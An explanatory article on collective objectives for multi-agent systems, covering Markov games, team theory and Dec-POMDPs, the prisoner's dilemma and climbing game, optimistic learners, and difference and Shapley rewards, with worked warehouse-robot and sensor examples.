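# Collective objectives for systems of many AI agents

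## What a collective objective is

A collective objective is a function that scores the joint behaviour of a group of agents, with higher scores meaning the group as a whole has done better. Engineers need one when they build a system out of many separate decision-makers, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, the routers of a communication network or a team of language models that write software together. Economists who combine people's utilities into one number call it a social welfare function, and researchers who train teams of robots call it a team reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called it the world utility and wrote it as G. Some problems have a cost to minimize instead of a score to maximize, in which case the cost is minus G.

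Wolpert and Tumer, of NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to control large systems with little or no central command. They assumed that each agent runs a learning algorithm that is good at raising whatever reward it receives, and asked which rewards a designer should give the agents to make G high. This is difficult because every agent can do well by its own reward while the group does badly by G.

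### Agents, policies and games

An agent is anything, such as a robot, a program or a person, that repeatedly observes some of its surroundings and then picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which usually gives each action a probability based on what the agent has observed. A joint action is the list of all agents' actions at one moment, and a joint policy is the list of all their policies. A reward is a number that an agent receives after each step. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over time.

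The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) simulated a warehouse with 8 pickers, 16 vehicles and 1,276 item locations. If all 24 workers choose a destination at once, there are more than 10^74 possible joint actions. No single controller can search that many, so the researchers gave the workers their own policies.

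The standard model of such a situation is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, in which agents with separate rewards act in a shared environment that changes as they act. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it by six parts: a set of agents, a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. At each step all agents act at once, and the current state and their joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's return is its first reward plus γ times its second, plus γ² times its third, and so on. Often each agent sees only part of the state. If there is only one state and one step, the model reduces to the payoff table of elementary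 game theory.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its own policy alone. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea through the deviation gain, the most that one agent could add to its expected reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. At an equilibrium, every agent's deviation gain is zero. A Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one equilibrium and may have many.

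The six ingredients include a reward for each agent but no score for the group. Someone has to add the group score, G, from outside. The definition of equilibrium does not refer to G, so an equilibrium can score well or badly on it. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a national economy. It has no objective of its own, but an analyst can choose one, such as average gross domestic product over time, and then ask how well people serve it by pursuing their own goals.

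### Four things that share the name

"The objective" of a group of agents may mean the designer's measure of the whole system, the reward used to train each agent, the goal written into the agents' instructions, or a function that the group's behaviour optimises though nobody chose it. G denotes only the designer's measure. In a warehouse, all four can differ.

Krnjaic and colleagues, at the warehouse-automation company Dematic and the University of Edinburgh, used pick rate as the G for their simulated warehouse. Pick rate is the number of order-lines the fleet completes per hour, where an order-line is one item and the quantity the customer wants. It leaves out travel distance and energy use, which they say matter to warehouse managers and which they hoped to add later. G is therefore a choice and need not cover everything its owner cares about. It also does not determine how the agents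 behave. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained teams to divide up tasks scattered over an area and found policies with nearly the same team return that coordinated very differently. Penalising agents for choosing a task that a teammate had also chosen changed their coordination but hardly changed the task return.

Workers in the Dematic simulation received individual rewards rather than the pick rate. A picker earned 0.1 for each item it loaded onto a vehicle. A vehicle earned 0.1 for each item it received and 0.1 for delivering the finished order. Every worker lost 0.01 per time step. A run in the largest single warehouse ended once the fleet had completed 80 orders of about five lines each, so the positive rewards totaled about 88 however the fleet behaved. The fleet's combined time penalty was 0.24 per step. Discounting aside, finishing sooner therefore raised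 both the summed reward and the pick rate.

The same does not hold for one worker's share. Suppose picker A sets off for an item that picker B would have reached sooner, and the delay lengthens the run by one step. The software bars a picker from a location that a colleague is already heading for, so B cannot go for the item instead. A gains 0.1 for the pick and loses 0.01 for the extra step. B loses 0.11, and the other 22 workers lose 0.01 each. The fleet's total reward falls by 0.24, so G falls even though A's own reward rises.

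A system with this kind of gap can still perform well. In that warehouse, the best of the trained fleets reached about 1,371 order-lines an hour, against 1,230 and 1,124 for two rules of thumb that Dematic uses. Other designers try to narrow the gap. *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a warehouse controller that gives each agent both a global and a local reward. The global reward is shared and computed from the change in the system's objective, and the local reward includes a term for the agent's effect on the others.

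Instructions are also separate from rewards. In the version of the Dematic fleet with a manager program, the manager assigned each worker a warehouse zone, which limited where the worker could go next but added nothing to its reward. Teams of language models rely far more on instructions. For example, MetaGPT, a software-writing system that Hao and colleagues survey, gives its agents the roles of project manager, architect and developer. If a warehouse operator replaced the manager program with a language model and told it to clear urgent orders first, that instruction would be a goal for the fleet, and it could conflict with both the pick rate and the workers' rewards.

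The function that nobody chose is the least obvious of the four, and traffic is a simple example. Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots by 2025, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), and its engineers try to forecast congestion, among other things. Suppose two robots each choose between two aisles. The main aisle is worth 10 to a robot that uses it alone and 6 to each robot if they share it. The side aisle is worth 5 alone and 2 each if shared. A robot in the side aisle gains by switching to the main aisle, since 6 is more than 5, so both end up there with a total of 12. If they had split up, the total would have been 15.

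Yet the robots' behaviour does maximise another quantity, which game theorists call a potential function. For each occupied aisle, take what one robot would get there alone and, if a second robot is there too, add what the second gets on joining. The sum over both aisles is 16 when both robots are in the main aisle, 15 when they split and 7 when both are in the side aisle. Whenever a robot gains by switching aisles, the sum rises by exactly that gain. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) gives the general formula for this function alongside the formula for total welfare, which is a different function. Robots that reliably move towards 16 are therefore maximising the potential function and not the fleet's collective objective, though an observer might confuse the two.

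Wolpert and Tumer make a similar distinction for a single agent. Its private utility is the function inside its learning program. Its personal utility is a function that an outside analyst uses to describe its behaviour, and the two can differ.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest example of a conflict between individual rewards and G has two agents, A and B. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table lists A's reward first, then B's, then the total.

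| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 (total 6) | 1, 4 (total 5) |
| A defects | 4, 1 (total 5) | 2, 2 (total 4) |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Either way, A gets 1 more by defecting. The same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. When an agent switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 1 and its partner loses 2, so their total reward, G, falls by 1. If both agents maximize their own reward, G is 4, the lowest possible total, rather than 6, the highest.

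In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times to see whether people would reach the equilibrium (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). They seem to have regarded the game as a counterexample to the claim that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. To explain the game to psychologists, Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

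The dilemma depends only on the order of the four rewards, which from highest to lowest go to a lone defector, mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and a lone cooperator. That order does not guarantee that mutual cooperation has the highest total. If a lone defector got 9 instead of 4, defection would still dominate and both agents would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but the highest total would be 10, reached when one agent defects and the other cooperates. A designer who took the sum as G would then want exactly one defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition that rules this out in a symmetric game: the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's. Here 3 exceeds 2.5, so mutual cooperation, which both agents prefer to mutual defection, also has the highest total.

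### Entropy and free energy

Some objectives score how random behaviour is as well as how well it does. The measure of randomness is entropy. If p(x) is the probability of option x, then

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where the sum runs over all options and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and greatest when all are equally likely; for two options the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain the formula by counting. Drop a very large number N of balls into a few equally likely buckets. The logarithm of the number of ways to arrive at given proportions, divided by N, approaches the entropy of those proportions. Even proportions can come about in vastly more ways than lopsided ones.

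Free energy combines entropy with cost:

F(p) = expected cost − H(p)/β.

Lower values of F are better. The positive number β, called the inverse temperature (a term from physics), sets the weight on cost relative to randomness. Suppose one agent chooses between two options with costs 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that it chooses the option with cost 0. The expected cost is 1 − p. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = β, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)). At β = 1, the agent chooses the option with cost 0 with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27.

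| Behaviour | Expected cost | Entropy | Free energy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheaper option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheaper option with probability 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.31 |
| Toss of a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.19 |

At β = 5 the probability of the lower-cost option rises to 0.993, and at β = 0.1 it falls to 0.525, close to a coin toss. With more options, the same calculation gives each one a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), which is the Boltzmann distribution from physics.

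Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer one reason to count randomness in an agent's favour even when it gives worse results on average. An agent starts from some default behaviour, and working out a better choice takes time and computation. In their model, the agent loses 1/β in utility for each unit of information it uses to depart from its default. It always takes the best option if 1/β is zero, and stays closer to its default as 1/β grows. They write the theory in terms of utilities to be maximised, so their quantity is free energy with the sign reversed. When the default gives every option the same probability, the only other difference from the formula above is a constant. Gottwald and Braun mention a more practical reason, which is that an entropy term keeps a learning agent trying different actions.

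The formula also applies to a group of agents if p is a distribution over their joint actions and the cost is minus G. Low free energy is then not the same as high G, just as the behaviour with the lowest free energy in the table does not have the lowest cost. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, uses a different quantity called variational free energy, which measures how badly an agent's beliefs fit its model and its observations.

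### Two tests for any individual reward

Whatever form G takes, a designer who wants agents to serve it has to check whether an agent that raises its own reward also raises G. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects while the other cooperates raises its own reward from 3 to 4 but lowers the total from 6 to 5. Picker A's detour fails in the same way.

The designer also has to ask whether an agent can learn from its reward. Giving every agent G itself as its reward guarantees that each agent's reward agrees with G, but *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that this reward becomes harder to learn from as the group grows, because every other agent's actions also change G. If all 24 warehouse workers received the fleet's summed reward, a picker's successful pick would add 0.2 to a total that 23 others were also changing, and the picker would have to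 work out from that total alone whether it had done anything useful.

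## Giving every agent the same reward

The simplest way to make individual rewards agree with G is to give every agent G. Economists call such a group a team. If the two players of the prisoner's dilemma each received the sum of both payoffs, each would earn 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other did, so the dilemma would disappear. A team can still do badly because its members may have different information or settle on a joint action that is decent but not the best.

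### Team theory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory of teams in 1972. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, describes the model. The world is in one of several states θ, whose probabilities everyone knows. Each agent i receives a private signal sᵢ that narrows down the state, and then acts. If the agents cannot talk, the team has to choose a decision rule dᵢ for each agent in advance, so as to maximise the expected value of

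G(θ, d₁(s₁), …, dₙ(sₙ)).

Each agent's decision rule uses only that agent's own signal. Much of team theory is about what agents should tell one another when communication has a cost. According to *Incentives in Teams*, the model suits large organisations, including centrally planned economies.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and it receives a penalty if they split up. Both signals are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they conflict with probability 0.32.

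If the penalty for splitting up is 2, the rescuers do best to follow their signals, for an expected score of 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, so they do best to ignore them and enter a door they agreed on beforehand, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both signals would have an expected score of 6 in either case. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but they are worth following only if the penalty is less than 18.75.

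### The Dec-POMDP

Unlike the rescuers, who act once, robots in a warehouse act repeatedly, and each action changes what comes next. The standard model for a team of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It modifies a Markov game so that all agents share one reward function and each agent has its own observations. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as a tuple of seven parts, ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩.

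| Part | Meaning | For the two rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | Rescuers 1 and 2 |
| S | The possible states of the world | Victim on the left, victim on the right |
| A | A set of actions for each agent | Enter left, enter right |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | Not needed, as the problem ends after one step |
| R | The shared reward, given the state and the joint action | 10, −10 or the penalty |
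| Ω | A set of possible observations for each agent | Signal left, signal right |
| O | The probability of each combination of observations | Each signal correct with probability 0.8 |

A full problem also needs a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states, and either a number of steps or a discount factor. Each agent's policy maps that agent's own history to an action, and G is the expected total of R. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, the model is a Dec-MDP. The rescuers' problem is not a Dec-MDP because both signals can be wrong.

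### Why separate observations make planning hard

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how much computation it takes to plan for a team. They asked whether any joint policy can reach an expected total reward of at least K, given a complete description of the problem and a number of steps smaller than the number of states. A computer can answer this in polynomial time for a single agent that sees the state, but the known exact methods take exponential time for a single agent with partial observations.

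Bernstein and colleagues proved that the question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate observations. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and an NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. No polynomial-time method can solve such a problem, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

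Planning for a team is harder than planning for one agent, even when the teammates' goals don't conflict. A single agent can work out the probability of each state from its own history and choose its next action accordingly. A team member also has to predict what its teammates will do, which depends on observations it hasn't seen. The planner therefore has to choose complete policies for all the agents together, covering every history that might occur. Garrido-Merchán counts the possible policies for two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each agent has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories and therefore 2⁷ = 128 policies, which makes 16,384 joint policies. With four steps there are about a billion, and with five about 5 × 10¹⁸.

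The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses the puzzle of covering a large grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles always match. In their team version, two agents each see one randomly chosen grid position and name a tile for it. The team loses 1 if the positions are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. A single agent that saw both positions could look for two tiles that fit. Agents that see one position each can be sure of avoiding the loss only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

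The same paper proved the result for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents and left the two-agent case open. Garrido-Merchán credits the journal version with settling it, so a team can face this difficulty even if its members together see everything. Some problems are easier because of their structure. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that solving a Dec-MDP is only NP-complete if the agents' actions do not affect one another's states or observations. For teams that act once, the general problem is NP-hard, but Radner showed that linear rules are optimal when all random quantities follow a normal distribution and the cost is quadratic, according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*. These hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case and do not rule out good policies for a particular warehouse.

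### The climbing game

Agents with a common reward can settle on a poor joint action even when there is nothing to observe. With a common reward, a Nash equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve by switching alone. The best joint action is always an equilibrium, because an agent that could raise its own reward by switching would raise everyone's. But an equilibrium may not be the best joint action, since an improvement may require two agents to switch together. Suppose two agents score 0 if both choose option 0, a prize K if both choose option 1, and a penalty if they differ. Both choosing option 0 is an equilibrium however large K is, because switching alone brings the penalty, so an equilibrium can fall short of the best joint action by any amount.

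In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) devised a game that leads learning agents into this trap. One agent chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first neither agent knows the rewards, and each faces a partner that acts almost at random. Against a uniformly random partner, the row agent's three actions earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, and the column agent's earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both therefore prefer their third action, and together they get 5. The row agent can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to its second action, and the column agent can raise it to 7 by doing the same. After that, any change by one agent alone lowers the reward,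 to −30 if that agent tries its first action. The agents can reach 11 only if both switch to their first action at once.

Claus and Boutilier observed this path in simulations of agents using Q-learning, in which an agent estimates each action's value and moves that estimate towards each new reward it receives. The researchers argued that such learners almost surely end at an equilibrium if they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. They found no assurance that it would be the best equilibrium. Agents that could see each other's actions did not do much better. They could learn that the top-left cell was worth 11, but they still judged each action by its average reward against the partner's past behaviour, and that average made the first action look bad.

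Researchers call this error relative overgeneralisation, and the game remains a common test for it. *QSIM* (2026) uses the game with its rows and columns rearranged and describes the cell worth 5 as a local optimum, although one agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by changing only its own action.

### Does a common reward ensure coordination?

It is natural to think that agents with the same reward will coordinate. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

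1. Whatever raises one agent's reward raises G.
2. Agents that keep improving their own policies end up at the highest G.
3. If several joint policies tie for the highest G, the agents pick the same one.
4. Each agent knows enough about what the others have seen to predict what they will do.
5. Each agent can tell from its reward whether its own action helped.

A common reward guarantees only that any change that raises one agent's reward also raises G. In the climbing game, a series of individual improvements can still stop at 7 when 11 is available.

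Agents with equally good policies can fail to coordinate in an even simpler game. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents that each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One pair may learn always to send 0 and another always to send 1. Both pairs score perfectly, but an agent from the first pair and an agent from the second score 0 together. This failure doesn't show up in training scores, so Garrido-Merchán recommends cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together.

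A related problem appeared in a cooking task in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), where two agents had to load a pot with onions, plate the soup and deliver it. One type of agent computed a Nash equilibrium at every stage. Another used a kind of equilibrium that is always unique, and at moderate settings it earned two to three times as much as its Nash partner. The researchers attribute the gap to the Nash method, which can pick different equilibria from one stage to the next. The partners earned different amounts, so this is not a pure case of a common reward.

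The rescuers cannot predict each other's actions, because neither can rely on the other to have received the same signal. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, the team therefore does best to ignore its information.

Agents also struggle to tell from a common reward whether their own actions helped, as in the warehouse example, and their experiments during training make this harder. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the probability that at least one is experimenting is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the 24 workers in the Dematic warehouse and an ε of 5%, that is 71%. For teams of language models, Su and Wu (2026) proved in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* that dividing a task among agents saves training data if the subtasks are independent,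 but loses much of that advantage if they are not.

### Communication and conventions

If one rescuer can tell the other its signal, both can follow that signal and get an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, as much as a planner who sees both signals. That message raises the team's expected score by 6 if the penalty for splitting up is 20, but by only 0.64 if the penalty is 2. More generally, if the agents can share all their observations, the team's planning problem becomes that of a single decision-maker. But communication can take time away from the task. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, which could spend the time pushing instead of talking.

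Agents can also make their plans public. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents write their policies as program code, which can respond to the partner's policy. In the one published run of the climbing game, both programs commit to the first action and earn 11. One agent uses a comment in its code to tell its partner that it is committing to cooperation and to ask the partner to do the same. A single run does not show how often this works.

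A convention is a rule the agents adopt in advance, such as always entering the left door. It needs no messages during the task, and it settles which of several equally good policies to use as long as everyone follows the same rule. It cannot use information that arrives later, which is why the rescuers' convention scores 0 where a message would give them 6. It also fails with a newcomer who learned a different rule, as with the two pairs that sent different symbols.

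### Optimistic learning

In the climbing game, the agents go wrong because they average over their partner's mistakes. An optimistic agent instead remembers the best reward each action has ever earned. These rewards are 11, 7 and 5 for the row agent's actions, and 11, 7 and 6 for the column agent's. Once both agents happen to try the top-left cell together, they both prefer their first action and keep choosing it.

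Optimism alone is not enough if there are several best cells. Claus and Boutilier also tested a game with two best cells worth 10 each and a penalty for agents that aimed at different ones. Fully optimistic agents did poorly because two of their actions looked equally good and they could not tell which one their partner would choose. Agents that weighted their optimism by the probability of a matching choice reached a best cell every time, though the experiment was preliminary. Later optimistic methods add the convention that an agent keeps its current action until it finds a better one.

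Matignon and colleagues compared several learners on the climbing game over 500 trials, after tuning each for its best performance. In one version of the game, the middle cell gave a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. In another, every cell gave one of two rewards at random. The table shows the share of trials that ended at the best joint action.

| Learner | Fixed rewards | Middle cell random | All cells random |
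|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Fully optimistic, with a convention | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Random rewards mislead the fully optimistic learner because it keeps the 14 as its estimate and ignores the 0. A hysteretic learner raises its estimates quickly after good results and lowers them slowly after bad ones, so it is optimistic but still takes bad results into account. Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action has earned its best reward and becomes less optimistic if that is rare. It did best overall, but it works only for games with a single state.

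Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a more general mathematical form. In place of the average of an action's possible rewards r, their agents use

(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)],

where E is the average over the partner's behaviour. The result is close to the ordinary average when β is near zero and close to the best possible reward when β is large. Against a random partner in the climbing game, β = 1 gives the row agent's three actions the values 9.9, 6.2 and 3.9, and the column agent's 9.9, 5.9 and 5.2. Both agents now prefer the action that leads to 11. Zhang and colleagues report more reliable coordination on cooperative benchmarks than they got from ordinary learners or earlier optimistic methods. They derived their decentralised learning rule for worlds in which each joint action has one certain outcome, however, so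 it does not settle how to stay optimistic when rewards are random.

### Central training

Agents that will later act alone can train together in a simulator, where a central program sees every agent's observations and actions and estimates the value of each joint action. The agents learn from these estimates and then act without the program. This removes some of the confusion about which agent did what, but Garrido-Merchán concludes that it does not guarantee which equilibrium the team will reach, and advises designers to combine it with a method for choosing one, such as optimistic learning. Designers can also split the central estimate into one part per agent, which makes it easy for the agents to act on but limits the tasks it can represent.

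There are also exact methods, which use an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share and gives each agent a rule for turning its private information into an action. Each rescuer has four possible rules, so there are 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand. But three agents with eight possible observations and four actions each have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step.

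If a central scheduler can see everything and direct every robot while the fleet is running, the team problem reduces to a single decision-maker choosing among many joint actions. Garrido-Merchán suggests making that choice manageable by considering only the robots that share an aisle. If the network becomes unreliable and each robot has to act on its own sensors, the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP, even though the fleet and its reward haven't changed.

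## Individual rewards that agree with the collective objective

In a large team with a common reward, it is hard for an agent to learn how its own action affected that reward. Designers can instead derive a separate reward for each agent from the collective objective G. Each reward should agree with G, and the agent should be able to learn from it. Wolpert and Tumer called these properties factoredness and learnability.

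### Factored and learnable rewards

An agent's reward is factored if, with the other agents' actions fixed, any change in its own action raises its reward exactly when that change raises the collective objective G. The two increases can differ in size. A common reward is factored because it equals G. In the prisoner's dilemma, if G is the total payoff, the individual payoffs are not factored, because defecting raises the defector's payoff but lowers the total.

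If every agent's reward is factored, a joint action is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can raise G by changing its own action alone. Such an equilibrium may still have a lower G than the best joint action, as in the climbing game.

Learnability is a signal-to-noise ratio. Wolpert and Tumer originally defined it as the average change in an agent's reward when its own action changes, divided by the average change when the other agents' actions change. Suppose 101 agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and G is the sum of their choices. If every agent receives G as its reward, an agent's switch from 0 to 1 adds 1 to its reward, while the other 100 choices make that reward vary with a standard deviation of 5. With 10,001 agents, the standard deviation is 50. If each agent's reward is only its own choice, the other agents add no noise, and the reward is still factored.

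According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a system cannot in general reach the ideal of being factored and having infinite learnability for all its agents, because the effect of one agent's action on G usually depends on what the others do. A reward can also be easy to learn from without being factored, like the pickers' reward in the Dematic warehouse, which left out most of the harm of delaying colleagues.

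### Difference rewards

A difference reward for agent i has the form

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − h(the other agents' actions),

where h can be any function that does not depend on agent i's own action. If agent i switches from action a to action b while the others stay put, h is the same before and after, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b, others) − G(a, others).

The agent's reward changes by exactly as much as G does, so every difference reward is factored, whatever h is. The common reward is the special case in which h is zero. Lawson and Wolpert explain in *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* why a better h helps. Subtracting h doesn't change the effect of the agent's own action, so the numerator of learnability stays the same. If h rises and falls with the other agents' contributions to G, subtracting it cancels much of their noise and shrinks the denominator.

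The "wonderful life" reward sets h to the value G would have had if the agent had taken a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him. The "aristocrat" reward sets h to the average of G over all the actions the agent might have taken. The table shows both rewards for an agent with three actions, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The default is action 3, and the average weights the three actions equally.

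| Agent's action | G | Wonderful life reward | Aristocrat reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

Suppose a teammate's success then adds 100 to G, whatever this agent does. Every entry in the G column rises by 100, and the other two columns stay the same.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat reward has the highest learnability of any difference reward. But it requires an average over the agent's actions, which can be hard to compute. The wonderful life reward needs only one recalculation of G.

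Any default action gives a factored reward, but some defaults are much easier to learn from than others. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, simulated 100 people who each chose three of four music formats. G was their total happiness, which depended on their tastes, their friends' choices and the price of music in each format. One version of the wonderful life reward compared each person's choice with having no formats. This version is close to the Groves mechanism, which economists use to reward people for their marginal contribution. Another version compared the choice with having all four formats, and it did better by more than two orders of magnitude, even though a person could not choose either default.

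### Shapley values

A designer may also want to divide G among the agents. Suppose three sensors together score one point for each distinct spot they cover. Sensors A and B cover spot 1, and C covers spot 2, so G is 2. If the default is to switch a sensor off, A's difference reward is 0, because B would still cover spot 1. B's is 0 for the same reason, and C's is 1.

The Shapley value instead averages what each sensor contributes when the sensors join one at a time, over all six possible orders. A adds a point only if it joins before B, which happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B's is also 0.5, and C's is 1. If A then moves to an empty third spot, G rises to 3 and every sensor adds one point in any order.

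| Position of A | Reward | A | B | C | Sum | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot 1, with B | Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spot 1, with B | Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spot 3, alone | Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Spot 3, alone | Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Only the Shapley values add up to G in both arrangements. In general, if v(S) is the value that a group S achieves without the others, and v of the empty group is 0, agent i's Shapley value is

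φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Ten agents form 1,024 possible groups, so an exact calculation soon becomes expensive. The value v need not be a score, and some researchers have used free energies.

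Individual rewards need to add up to G if the designer is sharing out a fixed sum of money. In training, this requirement can do harm, because a fair share may not be factored. Suppose spot 1 is worth 10 points, spot 2 is worth 4, and A and B both cover spot 1. Each has a Shapley value of 5. If A moves to spot 2, G rises from 10 to 14, but A's Shapley value falls to 4, so A stays at spot 1 if it maximises its Shapley value. A's difference reward rises from 0 to 4 with the same move, so A moves if it maximises that reward instead.

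Switching absent sensors off causes the problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows that Shapley values give correct training signals if absent agents act as they usually do instead of disappearing. Suppose B always covers spot 1 and A picks either spot with equal probability, so that G is 12 on average. A's contribution is then −2 if it picks spot 1 and +2 if it picks spot 2, whichever agent joins first. The difference of 4 between these contributions equals the difference in G between A's two choices. The agents' contributions now add up to G's departure from its average instead of to G.

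### The imperfect-devices experiment

Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert tested both kinds of difference reward on a problem that the physicists Damien Challet and Neil Johnson had posed in 2002. An engineer has m faulty measuring devices, and device j is off by a fixed distortion aⱼ. The task is to choose a subset whose average distortion is as close to zero as possible. Devices with distortions of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 are all poor on their own, for example, but their average is exactly right. The cost is

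ε = |Σ nⱼaⱼ| / Σ nⱼ,

where nⱼ is 1 if device j is in the subset and 0 otherwise. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this quantity G and minimises it. With the sign convention used here, G is −ε. A hundred devices have about 10³⁰ possible subsets, too many to check one by one.

A separate agent for each device decided at every step whether the device was in or out. The agent estimated the reward for each option, giving the most weight to recent results, and chose between them with Boltzmann probabilities. Wolpert's later free-energy method also uses these probabilities. All agents acted at random for the first 20 steps, then started learning one small group at a time so that the other agents' behaviour would not all change at once.

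The main test used 100 agents and ran for 200 steps. The researchers generated 20 sets of distortions and ran each method 50 times on each set, for 1,000 runs per method. They compared agents with common rewards, wonderful life rewards, and aristocrat rewards, as well as a greedy search that tried a new subset at each step and kept it if it was better than the best so far. Agents with the common reward had difficulty learning and did worse than the greedy search. Agents with aristocrat rewards did best.

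The researchers then varied the number of devices. More devices offer more ways to cancel out errors, but they also add noise for each learner. As devices were added, only the agents with aristocrat rewards improved faster than random selection did. Agents with the wonderful life reward did not, even though that reward is factored. At 1,000 devices, the gap between aristocrat rewards and greedy search reached a factor of twenty.

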